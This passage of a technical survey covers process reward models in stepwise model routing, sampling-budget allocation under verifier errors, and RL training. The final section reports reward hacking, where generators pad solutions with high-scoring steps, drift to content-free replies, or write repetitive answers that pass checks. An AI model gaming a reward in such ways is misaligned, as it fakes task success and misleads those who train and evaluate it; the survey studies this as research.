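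Suppose instead that earlier evidence had already made the solution look doomed, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.88 and 0.02. The same low score changes them to 0.03, 0.94 and 0.04. A rewrite would add only 2.4 points, less than the gain needed to justify it, so the policy keeps the step. The same score leads to opposite decisions in the two cases, which a fixed cut-off cannot produce.

To estimate the chance of each score in each state, the team ran the PRM on ProcessBench, where human annotations give the true state. They used the Omni-MATH solutions for routing on AIME and the GSM8K solutions for routing on MATH-500. The only other model-specific input is how often each model gets its next step right. The SARSOP planner then finds a policy for any token price in about five seconds, without reinforcement learning. To save time, the system runs the planner only when the probability of a new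 error is close to that of the most likely state, and otherwise keeps the step.

The model makes some doubtful simplifications. It assumes that a solution never recovers from an error, but Agnihotri and Kapoor found that a generator sometimes does. It also uses a single accuracy for each model, regardless of problem difficulty. The observation includes the lowest earlier score, which the policy has already used in previous updates, and counting it again could make the policy overestimate the probability that a solution is lost. If the PRM misses an error and keeps giving high scores to the steps that follow, the policy may treat those scores as independent evidence that the solution is correct, even though they all stem from the same missed error.

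### Results with clean scores

AutoMix-PRM is the team's version of *AutoMix* that replaces the small model's self-verification with PRM scores. With correctly padded text, the three policies and AutoMix-PRM performed as follows:

| | MATH-500: CPT(50%) | MATH-500: CPT(95%) | MATH-500: ΔIBC | AIME: CPT(50%) | AIME: CPT(95%) | AIME: ΔIBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMix-PRM | 23.9% | 54.0% | 0.95 | 43.8% | 81.0% | 0.07 |
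| TRIM-Thr | 9.5% | 25.1% | 4.75 | 23.5% | 42.9% | 1.81 |
| TRIM-Agg | 7.3% | 17.2% | 5.67 | 12.4% | 38.0% | 2.50 |
| TRIM-POMDP | 6.3% | 18.0% | 5.86 | 16.0% | 28.2% | 5.00 |

Most of the saving comes from routing steps instead of whole problems. Replacing the cut-off with a more elaborate policy saves another 7 to 8 percentage points on MATH-500 at the 95% level, and 5 to 15 on AIME.

Solutions that mix steps from both models can also beat the strong model alone. Using 30% of the strong model's tokens, TRIM-Agg solved 87.0% of MATH-500 problems, while the strong model alone solved about 82%. One likely reason is that the PRM checks every step the weaker model writes, whereas the strong model's steps go unchecked when it runs alone.

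*TRIM* concludes that TRIM-POMDP is better on small budgets and TRIM-Agg on large ones. The MATH-500 figures fit this, though the differences are about one point. On AIME the order is reversed, as TRIM-Agg needs a smaller budget to recover half the gap and TRIM-POMDP needs a clearly smaller one to recover 95% of it.

### The left-padding test

For the noise test, the team ran the PRM with padding on the left, which probably let filler tokens leak into the scores. They trained TRIM-Agg on these noisy scores and compared it with TRIM-Thr on OlympiadBench, with both policies using noisy scores there too. The table sets the results beside those for clean scores:

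| | TRIM-Thr, clean | TRIM-Thr, noisy | TRIM-Agg, clean | TRIM-Agg, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPT(50%) | 20.5% | 27.6% | 14.1% | 23.1% |
| CPT(80%) | 33.0% | 66.5% | 28.5% | 38.8% |
| CPT(95%) | 47.0% | 83.3% | 43.0% | 45.0% |
| ΔIBC | 1.31 | 0.38 | 2.57 | 1.16 |

At the 95% level, the noise raised TRIM-Thr's token use from 47% to 83% of the strong model's. A random router would need about 95%, so routing on the noisy scores saved very little. TRIM-Agg's token use rose only from 43% to 45%. *TRIM* concludes that policies trained by reinforcement learning can learn to be robust to PRM noise, while simple thresholds cannot.

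The padding must have caused TRIM-Thr's losses by changing which steps scored higher than others, because the cost curve already covers many cut-offs and so rules out a badly placed one. The padding seems to have disrupted the ranking least among the very lowest scores, since recovering the first half of the gap still cost only 28%. Catching the remaining errors presumably meant raising the cut-off past many correct steps that now scored no better than wrong ones.

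TRIM-Agg was not robust at every budget. With corrupted scores, it needed 9.0 percentage points more of the strong model's tokens to recover half the gap than with clean scores, while TRIM-Thr needed 7.2 more. The average benefit per token relative to always using the strong model (ΔIBC plus 1) also fell by about 40% for both methods, from 2.31 to 1.38 for TRIM-Thr and from 3.57 to 2.16 for TRIM-Agg. TRIM-Agg did better than TRIM-Thr with both clean and corrupted scores, but it lost much less than TRIM-Thr only at the higher accuracy levels.

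It is unclear how much of TRIM-Agg's loss came from noise, because the clean and noisy versions were also trained on different problems. The clean version learned on fewer than 500 AIME problems and the noisy one on MATH-500. AIME is closer to OlympiadBench in difficulty, which may have favoured the clean version. A policy trained on clean MATH scores would have isolated the effect of the noise. TRIM-Thr isn't trained, so its comparison is unaffected. The paper gives no margins of error. The 38-point difference between the noisy policies is too large to be due to chance, but the two-point rise in TRIM-Agg's CPT(95%) could be.

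TRIM-Agg was trained on the same corruption it was tested on, so it could learn how left-padded scores relate to correct answers. The experiment doesn't show how a policy trained on clean scores would perform if a software update later introduced the fault. It also doesn't show what would happen if someone fixed the padding without retraining the policy, which would then give too little weight to scores that had become reliable.

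TRIM-Agg's other inputs may have helped it with this particular fault. Left padding probably distorts the scores of early steps most, and a network that receives the step's position can learn to give those scores less weight. It can also rely on step length and position when a score is uninformative. A network that receives only the score could do neither, and the paper doesn't test one.

The paper reports no results for TRIM-POMDP under left padding, or on OlympiadBench even with clean scores. It calls the system robust to miscalibration because the system treats scores as uncertain evidence, but the system learned how uncertain they are from correctly padded text. In the worked example, a sound solution had a 10% chance of producing the low score. If padding raised that to 40% and left the other two chances unchanged, the probability of a new error would be 16%. A policy still using the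 old figures would estimate 37% and request many unnecessary rewrites.

Refitting would take fairly little work. The ProcessBench annotations would still be valid, so the team would only need to rescore the solutions with the fault present, in batches like those of the live system, and re-estimate the distributions. But someone would first have to notice that the scores had changed.

### Does modelling noise explain the AIME results?

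The paper offers indirect evidence that TRIM-POMDP is robust to noisy scores. It measures how well the lowest step score in a solution by the cheap model predicts whether the final answer is right. The AUROC is 0.94 on MATH-500, 0.90 on OlympiadBench and 0.84 on AIME, so the PRM is least reliable on AIME. TRIM-POMDP's advantage over the cut-off method, TRIM-Thr, is also largest on AIME, where its ΔIBC is 2.76 times that of TRIM-Thr, compared with 1.23 times on MATH-500. The paper takes this as a sign that accounting for uncertainty matters more when scores are noisier.

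However, the two problem sets differ in more than PRM noise. The strong model solves only about 28% of the AIME problems, so many solutions will fail whatever the policy does. A policy that recognises them and stops requesting rewrites would gain more on AIME even with perfect scores.

The figure of 2.76 also depends heavily on results at very small budgets. At 50% and 95% recovery, TRIM-POMDP's benefit per token on AIME is 3.1 and 3.4 times that of always using the strong model, so the average of 6.0 implied by its ΔIBC must come from much higher values at low levels of recovery. The gap between the models is about 80 problems, so each of the 100 levels corresponds to less than one problem, and a few lucky early rewrites could raise the average considerably. The CPT(95%) figures, 28% compared with 43%, are firmer evidence that TRIM-POMDP is better than the cut-off on AIME.

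TRIM-Agg's ΔIBC was 1.19 times that of the cut-off on MATH-500, 1.96 times on OlympiadBench and 1.38 times on AIME. If PRM noise were the main reason for a learned policy's advantage, the ratio should be highest on AIME, but it was highest on OlympiadBench.

AutoMix-PRM is the strongest counterexample. It also treats PRM scores as noisy evidence, but its ΔIBC on AIME was 0.07, hardly better than random routing and far below that of the plain cut-off. *TRIM* attributes this to unreliable scores on hard problems. That may be part of the reason, but the scores probably also lack information the router needs. The weak model fails nearly nine out of ten AIME problems, so AutoMix-PRM mostly has to decide which of those problems the strong model could solve. A score for the weak model's failed attempt is little help in predicting that, however well the router models the score's errors.

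The scores are better at showing where a solution goes wrong, which is what the stepwise policies need, than at comparing whole solutions. The stepwise policies can also act before later steps build on the mistake. Even a crude cut-off that can act this early beats a careful noise model that can choose only between whole solutions.

### Learning from true answers

TRIM-Agg can compensate for noise in the PRM's scores because its reward depends on whether the final answer matches the answer key, and the scores are only an input. If the PRM gives high scores to a certain kind of bad step, a policy that relies on those scores gets more wrong answers and loses reward, so training pushes it to rely on them less. Training wouldn't make this correction if the policy were rewarded for high PRM scores.

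The network can also learn complicated corrections. If padding made middling scores a better sign of a correct step than high ones, TRIM-Agg could learn to rewrite high-scoring steps and keep middling ones, which a cut-off can't do because it keeps every step that scores above it. But training cannot restore information that the padding has destroyed, which would explain at least part of the fall in TRIM-Agg's ΔIBC.

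*R2V Agent* (Hemadri, Mohammed et al., 2026) applies the same arrangement to software agents, where a small model chooses actions and a router decides when a larger one should take over. The verifiers are simple programs. For terminal tasks, the verifier checks the output for signs of success or failure, among other clues. The router receives the average, spread, best and worst of the verifier's scores for several possible actions, along with measures of the small model's uncertainty. Its training signal is whether the small model's whole attempt succeeded.

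They also prove a useful result for a single routing decision. Let $q$ be the true probability that the small model will fail given the router's inputs, $\hat q$ the router's estimate of it, and $\kappa$ the cost of a failure. Using $\hat q$ instead of $q$ adds an expected cost of at most

$$\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\,|\hat q-q|.$$

This limit doesn't depend on how well the verifier is calibrated. Its scores can be on any scale, as long as the router learns how they relate to failure. Scores that carry little information about failure still hurt routing, because even an exact $q$ would then hardly vary from step to step.

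On TerminalBench, a set of 89 terminal tasks, the small models succeeded 81.1% of the time alone and 93.3% with the router, which called the large model for 33.9% of steps. A hand-written router had to call it for 66.0% of steps to reach similar reliability. The training labels are crude, though, because they mark every step of a failed attempt as risky, including the sound ones, and don't record whether the large model would have done better.

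### Routing without a PRM

Two later stepwise routers for mathematics avoid PRM noise by using the generator's confidence instead. *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (Si, Lee and Bastani, 2026) gives a small network a confidence measure for the mathematical tokens in each step, plus simple facts such as the step's length and position. The network learns from final answers and adjusts its cut-off during training.

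With open Qwen models, this router did about as well as reward-guided speculative decoding with a small PRM. On MATH500 it scored 82.8% to the PRM system's 79.8%, but used 17% more computation. On Omni-MATH it scored 29.1% to the PRM system's 30.0%, with slightly less computation. When GPT-4.1-mini was the strong model, the PRM system was cheaper and more accurate on MATH500, scoring 87.1% to the router's 85.0%. Si and colleagues suggest that their router did worse there because OpenAI's interface reveals only the five most probable tokens at each position, which gives the learned policy a poorer measure of confidence.

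They also note that this kind of training handles mistakes by the program that checks final answers badly. If the program fails to recognise two forms of the same expression, for example, the policy learns from false outcomes and often becomes too cautious. They therefore used a specialised answer checker during training. TRIM-Agg has the same weakness because, although it can learn to discount a bad score, it cannot correct a bad reward.

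RoRo, the router in *Rubric-Guided Process Reward for Stepwise Model Routing* (Ye, Guo and colleagues, 2026), measures how uncertain the generator was about each token. Its training reward includes a learned judge's rating of the routing decisions, because a correct final answer doesn't show which rewrites were worthwhile. The policy may therefore learn to make decisions that the judge wrongly rates highly. The reward also depends on whether the final answer matches the true one, which limits the damage. Removing the judge's rating lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on MATH-500 and 3.4 on Omni-MATH, so the rating helped overall.

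Ye and colleagues also compared their router with *TRIM* and reward-guided speculative decoding. The table shows average accuracy over five problem sets when each system could use a given share of the strong model's computation. The strong model was Qwen3-14B and the weaker one was Qwen3-1.7B.

| | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random routing | 56.0% | 59.8% | 63.4% |
| Reward-guided speculative decoding | 57.9% | 62.9% | 66.8% |
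| *TRIM* | 59.3% | 63.8% | 68.6% |
| RoRo | 61.0% | 65.5% | 70.0% |

*TRIM* beat the PRM-based cut-off by only 0.9 to 1.8 points. GlimpRouter, which applies a fixed cut-off to the generator's uncertainty, came within half a point of *TRIM* at every budget. These results suggest that a learned policy may add little when a simple rule already uses a good signal. They don't contradict the earlier results, because these models wrote much longer solutions than those in the original experiments and the cost measure was different.

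## Sampling budgets when the verifier makes mistakes

A stepwise router can have a stronger model rewrite a bad step, but a system with only one generator has to try the problem again. If many problems share a fixed number of attempts, the system must also decide which problem gets the next one. *Give Up to Get More* studies this decision for whole answers. A verifier checks each answer, and the system stops attempting a problem once the verifier accepts an answer to it.

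### Choosing the next problem

Suppose each attempt on a problem is right with probability $p$, the problem's pass rate. If there is no verifier and the system fixes the number of attempts in advance, attempt $k+1$ helps only when the first $k$ were all wrong. It therefore adds

$$p(1-p)^k$$

to the expected number of problems with at least one right answer. This value is highest at $p=1/(k+1)$ and low for both very easy and nearly hopeless problems. Rules that give harder problems more attempts, such as the sample-size rule described earlier, ignore the hopeless end. On MATH problems with Pythia-1.4B, a very weak model, an ideal division of 16 attempts per problem solved 8.4 percentage points more problems than an equal one. The sample-size rule captured none of that gain, even with the true pass rates. With Llama-3-70B, which is right on nearly half its attempts, it captured 74% of a 7.6-point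 gain.

With a verifier, the system can choose which problem to try next after each attempt. The simplest policy is round-robin, which gives every unsolved problem one attempt in turn. *Give Up to Get More* compares it with three policies that estimate each problem's pass rate and lower the estimate after every failure. One picks the problem with the highest estimate. Another, called UCB, picks the problem with the highest optimistic estimate. The third, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible pass rate at random for each problem and picks the problem with the highest draw.

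These policies need initial estimates that differ between problems. When they began with the same estimate for every problem, none beat round-robin by more than 0.3 points. When they began with a related model's past results on the same problems, Thompson sampling raised the share solved by Pythia-1.4B from 14% to 27%, and the other two did about as well. Adding noise to those past results shrank the gain, which reached zero when their rank correlation with the true pass rates fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. The experiment replayed stored answers and used a perfect verifier.

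### Why errors shrink the gain but keep the order

As before, the verifier accepts a share $\alpha$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\beta$ of right ones. It accepts an attempt on problem $i$ with probability

$$a_i = p_i(1-\beta) + (1-p_i)\alpha,$$

and a share $\pi_i = p_i(1-\beta)/a_i$ of the answers it accepts are right. Until the problem leaves the pool, each attempt therefore produces a right, accepted answer with probability

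$$\pi_i a_i = p_i(1-\beta).$$

The false-accept rate cancels out and $1-\beta$ is the same for every problem, so the best choice for the next attempt is still the unsolved problem with the highest pass rate, as with a perfect verifier.

This argument assumes that the policy has access to the pass rates, that attempts are independent and use the same amount of compute, and that a wrong accepted answer is no worse than no answer. It also assumes equal error rates on all problems, which is doubtful for a PRM. If a problem has a pass rate of 0.3 but the PRM accepts only 10% of its right answers, each attempt has a 0.03 chance of producing an accepted right answer. For a problem with a pass rate of 0.1 where the PRM accepts 54% of right answers, that chance is 0.054, so this problem should come first.

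Even when false accepts leave the order of problems unchanged, they make that order matter less, because a hopeless problem leaves the pool once a wrong answer to it is accepted. For example, a pool might contain 60 hopeless problems and 40 with a pass rate of 5%, with a budget of 2,000 attempts. With a perfect verifier, round-robin spends most of the budget on the hopeless problems and solves about 28 of the others, while a policy that starts with the solvable problems needs about 800 attempts to solve all 40.

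If the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, a hopeless problem leaves the pool after 20 attempts on average and a solvable one after about 10. Clearing the whole pool then takes about 1,610 attempts, so both policies will almost always finish within the budget. Each ends with about 20 right answers and 80 wrong ones, regardless of the order in which it tries the problems.

Simulations with stored answers show the same collapse. The table gives the percentage points that Thompson sampling gained over round-robin, at 16 attempts per problem and with past results from a related model:

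| Problems and generator | No errors | 1% of wrong answers accepted | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 11.1 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| MATH, Pythia-6.9B | 11.7 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 0.3 |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-8B | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.3 |

At the 5% rate, round-robin with Pythia-1.4B solved 12.7% of the problems and returned wrong answers to 79.4%. False rejects did little harm, because a later attempt can make up for a rejected one. When the verifier rejected a fifth of correct answers, the gain changed by between −0.2 and +1.3 points.

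*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reports a similar effect for another allocation rule, Reset and Discard. At intermediate budgets, false accepts lowered the share of problems that Reset and Discard solved. They raised the share solved by the weaker baseline, which otherwise persists with hard problems for too long, because false accepts end its attempts at some of them. Both changes narrowed the gap between the two methods.

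### A PRM as the verifier

*Give Up to Get More* also replaced the simulated verifier with real reward models, including a Qwen PRM that scored each answer by its lowest step score. The generator was Llama-3.1-8B, and the tests used only problems on which it was right less than 30% of the time. There were 173 such problems in MATH-500 and 414 in GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions. The experiment set the PRM's threshold on half the problems so that it accepted either 1% or 5% of wrong answers. The table shows how round-robin performed, as percentages of all problems:

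| Problems | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | 2 attempts: solved / falsely accepted | 16 attempts: solved / falsely accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, perfect verifier | 0% | 100% | 25.6 / 0 | 97.7 / 0 |
| MATH-500, strict PRM | 1% | 15% | 3.5 / 1.5 | 18.2 / 9.7 |
| MATH-500, lenient PRM | 5% | 54% | 12.6 / 7.2 | 46.0 / 38.4 |
| GPQA, perfect verifier | 0% | 100% | 23.3 / 0 | 90.0 / 0 |
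| GPQA, strict PRM | 1% | 2% | 0.3 / 2.1 | 2.1 / 11.3 |
| GPQA, lenient PRM | 5% | 3% | 0.8 / 7.9 | 4.2 / 30.0 |

A PRM with a 5% false-accept rate accepts one in twenty wrong answers, but the share of its accepted answers that are wrong can be higher or lower than 5%. On MATH-500 with two attempts, the lenient PRM accepted an answer for 19.8% of the problems, and over a third of those answers were wrong.

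The PRM also did worse on the hard problems than on MATH-500 as a whole, where it accepted 72% of right answers at the same false-accept rate. Choosing problems well still helped with the PRM, but less than with the perfect verifier. With two attempts per problem, Thompson sampling gained 2.5 points over round-robin with the perfect verifier, 1.1 with the strict PRM and 1.7 with the lenient one, though the last figure is also consistent with no gain.

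On GPQA, no policy with a learned verifier solved more than about 1% of the problems in two attempts. With 16 attempts, these policies solved 2% to 4%, compared with 90% for a perfect verifier. The samples included correct answers that the reward models failed to identify. Better allocation would not have helped much either, because past results from Llama-3.1-70B poorly predicted which problems the smaller model could solve. Thompson sampling scored 2.7 points lower than round-robin even with the perfect verifier.

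In *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) describe a system that chooses a search method for each problem and uses Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to steer the search and select the answer. The system raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 43.8% to 65.4%, but the gain was again smaller on hard problems, in this case those at the highest of five difficulty levels. They attribute this to less reliable verification, but the generator also writes fewer correct solutions at that level, so the PRM may not be the only cause.

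### The ceiling on repeated attempts

The share $\pi_i$ contains no term for the number of attempts. It is the same ceiling that Agrawal and colleagues used to argue for fewer false accepts in best-of-N. With the lenient PRM's rates on hard MATH-500 problems, a problem with a pass rate of one in ten gives

$$\pi = \frac{0.1\times0.54}{0.1\times0.54+0.9\times0.05} = 55\%.$$

If only one attempt in a hundred is right, 10% of accepted answers are right. More attempts make it likelier that the PRM accepts something, but they raise the chances of a right and a wrong answer in the same proportion:

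| Pass rate | Accepted answers that are right | 2 attempts: right / wrong answer accepted | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82% | 29% / 6% | 80% / 17% | 82% / 18% |
| 10% | 55% | 10% / 9% | 44% / 37% | 54% / 45% |
| 1% | 10% | 1% / 10% | 6% / 54% | 10% / 88% |

When problems vary in difficulty, the share of accepted answers that are correct can fall as the number of attempts per problem increases. Easy problems tend to get an accepted answer early, so later acceptances come mostly from hard ones. In the MATH-500 test with the lenient PRM, the share fell from 64% with two attempts per problem to 54% with 16.

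Later work credits this limit to Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write programs for two sets of coding tasks, used each set's ordinary unit tests as the verifier, and checked the accepted programs with a much larger set of tests. If only 70% of a weak model's accepted programs are right, a stronger model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt will be better, however many attempts the weak model gets. Stroebl and colleagues found several models whose accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

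They also showed that the best number of attempts can be small even when computation is free, if wrong answers do harm. When a wrong program cost four times as much as a right one was worth, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. The formula for the value of an attempt suggests why. If a wrong accepted answer costs $c$ times the value of a right one, an attempt is worth

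$$p(1-\beta) - c(1-p)\alpha.$$

With the lenient PRM's rates, this is positive only if the pass rate exceeds 8.5% for $c=1$ or 27% for $c=4$. Once the easier problems are gone, another round of attempts may do more harm than good.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, tested the limit on more models and verifiers. Across 17 models on the HumanEval coding tasks, the share of wrong programs that the ordinary unit tests accepted ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues that weak models suffer more from false accepts, because their finding concerns the share of accepted programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that are accepted. If a weak model is right 10% of the time, a strong one is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept every right program, then at those false-accept rates 12% of the weak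 model's accepted programs would be wrong. Only 3% of the strong model's would be, because it writes far fewer wrong programs to begin with.

A stricter threshold can raise the accuracy ceiling, but it requires more attempts. For a problem with a pass rate of 10%, switching from the lenient PRM to the strict one raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 55% to 62.5%. It also raises the average number of attempts before the PRM accepts an answer from 10 to 42.

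Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out how far this can go. They use the ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong ones as the threshold varies. If the curve starts at zero with slope $m$, the accuracy of resampling approaches

$$\frac{mp}{mp+1-p}$$

as the threshold becomes stricter. A slope of 20 would cap accuracy at 69% for a pass rate of 10%. The cap disappears only if some right answers score higher than every wrong one, which confident errors prevent. Best-of-N approaches the same limit but needs more computation to get equally close. Dorner and colleagues also prove that results with few attempts generally can't predict results with many, because they depend on opposite ends of the curve. Two verifiers can look equally good in a small trial and then diverge. Their tests on GSM8K and MATH500 agreed with the theory.

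### Errors that retuning can absorb

Some verifier errors can be corrected by changing the threshold. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-70B and the smaller 8B version. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often. After Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each generator's right answers passed, only 9 did, which is what chance would produce. The fixed threshold had favored the larger model because its answers, both right and wrong, received higher scores.

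The best threshold also depends on the number of attempts. On a set of software-repair tasks, an agent with one attempt per task resolved 32.5% of them. Discarding patches that a verifier scored below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because some of the discarded patches were correct and the agent had no other attempt to replace them. A planner fitted to a small labelled sample used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Averaged over the numbers of attempts, the planner came within 0.33 points of the best possible choice, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell 2.62 points short.

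Random noise is harder to remove, and its effect depends on its form. In *When to Ask for Help*, Zhang (2026) simulated a robot controlled by a fast system that could call on a slower, more capable one. The controller called the slow system whenever the estimated probability that the fast system would fail exceeded a threshold. This estimate is not a PRM score, but the decision resembles stepwise routing. Zhang compared this controller with one that called the slow system every fourth step, and retuned the threshold each time so that both made about the same number of calls.

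In one test, Zhang added normally distributed noise to every estimate. As the noise's standard deviation rose from 0.05 to 0.90, on a signal confined to values between 0 and 1, the threshold's advantage in success rate fell from 4.9 points to 1.3. Noise this large must weaken the rank correlation between the estimate and the true difficulty, not preserve it, as Zhang claims in explaining why an advantage remained. But a high estimate still indicated greater difficulty on average, so acting on it remained worthwhile.

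The other test replaced the estimate with a random number on some of the steps. The advantage was 4.1 points with no replacements and 3.4 points with 30% of the steps replaced. It shrank substantially once more than about half were replaced, and was indistinguishable from zero from about 80%. A controller with a fixed schedule was unaffected because it never used the estimate.

Both kinds of noise were independent from step to step, which makes them easier to handle than most PRM errors. Failures in the simulation came in bursts, so a controller could probably have filtered out some of the noise by averaging neighbouring estimates. Averaging helps much less when errors carry over from one step to the next, as a PRM's often do.

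### Information the scores don't contain

The lenient PRM accepted 5% of the wrong answers to hard GPQA problems but only 3% of the right ones. A policy trained on true outcomes could learn to return rejected answers instead, but this would raise accuracy only from the average pass rate of 12% to about 12.2%. Moving the threshold wouldn't help much either. On GPQA problems with pass rates below 20%, the PRM's AUROC was 0.44, so reversing its scores would give 0.56, which is still close to chance.

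TRIM-Agg could adapt to left-padded scores because they still distinguished many good steps from bad ones. The scores on these GPQA problems barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so no policy that relies on them alone can choose much better than chance.

Past results on the same problem can supply some of the missing information, but they can't show whether a particular answer is correct. If they show that the problem's pass rate is about 1%, the system should distrust any answer the PRM accepts. On a hard MATH-500 problem with that pass rate, only 13% of the answers accepted by even the strict PRM would be correct, so returning no answer may be the best option.

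Additional verifiers can provide more information about an answer if they make different mistakes. Iyengar compared a single verdict from a language-model judge, chosen at random from a pool of eight, with a majority vote over nine such verdicts. On GPQA, voting reduced the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and slightly increased it for right ones. With 64 attempts per problem, voting raised the share of problems solved by 4.8 percentage points. On MATH-500, voting increased the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right ones, and the share of problems solved barely changed. A third of the wrong answers had each been accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more verdicts mostly repeated the same mistakes.

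## Reinforcement learning on noisy step rewards

Reinforcement learning on PRM scores trains the generator to write more of the kinds of steps that the PRM scores highly. If the PRM overrates some kind of bad step, the generator learns to write more of those too. The decision policies in the earlier sections leave the generator unchanged, so a wrong score harms only the solutions it applies to. TRIM-Agg, the learned routing policy, could discount bad scores because its reward depended on true final answers, but training has no such check when the scores themselves are the reward.

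### Summed scores and lowest scores

Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with all the reward that follows it. When the rewards are PRM scores, a step's credit is the sum of the scores from that step to the end of the solution. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) identifies this summation as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs, in which a generator raises its reward without getting better at the task. The generator can increase the sum by adding steps that score well, whether or not they help solve the problem.

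Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead. If a solution has steps $1,\dots,n$ with scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$, and step $w$ has the lowest score, the credit for step $t$ under the two rules is

$$G_t^{\text{sum}}=\sum_{i=t}^{n} r_i, \qquad\qquad G_t^{\text{min}}=\begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t\le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w.\end{cases}$$

The steps before the worst one share its score because they led up to it, and the steps after it get nothing because they don't affect the minimum. Many systems already choose among finished solutions in the same way, by their lowest step score.

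The PRM in these experiments can give wrong steps negative scores. Suppose it scores a wrong and a right three-step solution as follows:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution: score | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Credit by sum | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Credit by minimum | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Right solution: score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Credit by sum | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Credit by minimum | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

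Under the sum, the faulty second step still earns positive credit because the next step's score outweighs its negative score. The right solution has the higher total, but the generator can reverse that by adding two general remarks, scoring 0.9 each, to the start of the wrong one. The wrong solution then totals 2.8, against 2.4 for the right one. Under the minimum, the remarks don't change the wrong solution's score of −0.6.

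Summing step scores also makes uniform inflation harmful. In the first section's example, inflated scores did little damage to training because each answer got one score, and the method subtracts the average reward of a group of answers. If every step scores 0.1 too high, a sum adds 1.0 to a ten-step solution and 0.3 to a three-step one, so the longer solution keeps an advantage after the average is subtracted. Using the minimum step score instead adds 0.1 to both, which the subtraction removes.

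PURE needs only a small change to existing training code. It multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores,

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i ,$$

and then sums the results as usual. At $T=0.1$, the value used in training, the step that scored −0.6 gets almost all the weight, so the sum is very close to the minimum.

### How training with PURE went

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 competition problems. In one setting the PRM provided the only reward. In another, the only reward came from checking final answers. A third used the PRM throughout and added the answer check for a tenth of the problems. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks with the minimum rule:

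| Model | Before training | PRM only | Answer check only | PRM, plus answer check on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |

With the sum rule, training collapsed at about step 25. By step 80, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had fallen to around 30%, well below its starting level. Adding the answer check for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. With the minimum rule, runs that used the PRM took about 30% as many steps to reach a given accuracy on MATH-500 as runs that used the answer check alone.

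The minimum rule delayed reward hacking but did not stop it. With the PRM as the only reward, the PRM's scores kept rising after step 270 while the share of right answers fell sharply. The table does not show this because it reports the best saved version of each model. The runs that also used some true answers stayed stable and did best, although for Qwen2.5-Math-7B the 5.0-point advantage over training on the answer check comes almost entirely from one set of 40 problems. The advantage averages 0.6 points on the other four sets. The gains for the other two models are spread more evenly.

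The late failure occurred when the generator drifted towards replies with no mathematical content, which the PRM scored highly. A PRM scores each step without access to later steps, so its score for a harmless opening does not reflect whether that opening is the whole answer. The minimum rule does not prevent this, because a reply without mathematics contains no mathematical error. An answer check rejects such replies immediately. Checking a tenth of the problems was probably enough because the generator's input did not indicate which ones had an answer key.

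Other details of the reward also created weaknesses. One variant subtracted an average step reward at every step, which penalised solutions for having more steps, and the generator learned to write each solution as one very long step. Another run combined both rewards but doubled the PRM's share, and the generator began to produce long, repetitive answers that passed the answer check. Neither the check nor the PRM penalised the repetition, and training collapsed within five updates.

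### Using the PRM only to locate an error

Liu and colleagues, who chose the 0.8 cut-off discussed earlier, propose a more cautious design that relies less on the PRM, called verifiable prefix policy optimisation (VPPO). It first checks the final answer. A right answer gets a reward of 1, whatever the PRM's scores are. If the answer is wrong, the PRM locates the first error. The steps before it get 0.5, and the rest of the solution gets 0.

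Suppose the generator writes two answers of equal length, one right and the other wrong but sound for the first 40% of its text. The sound part of the wrong answer earns 0.5 and the rest earns 0, so the average rewards of the two answers are 1 and $0.4\times0.5=0.2$, and the group average is 0.6. After subtracting the group average, the right answer gets +0.4, the sound part of the wrong answer gets −0.1, and the rest gets −0.6. An answer check alone would give the whole wrong answer −0.5. If both answers are wrong and sound for the first 40%, the sound parts get +0.3 and the rest get −0.2, while an answer check alone would provide no signal.

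A wrong answer earns a reward of at most 0.5, wherever the PRM places the error. The PRM's scores affect the reward only through which side of the cut-off they fall on.

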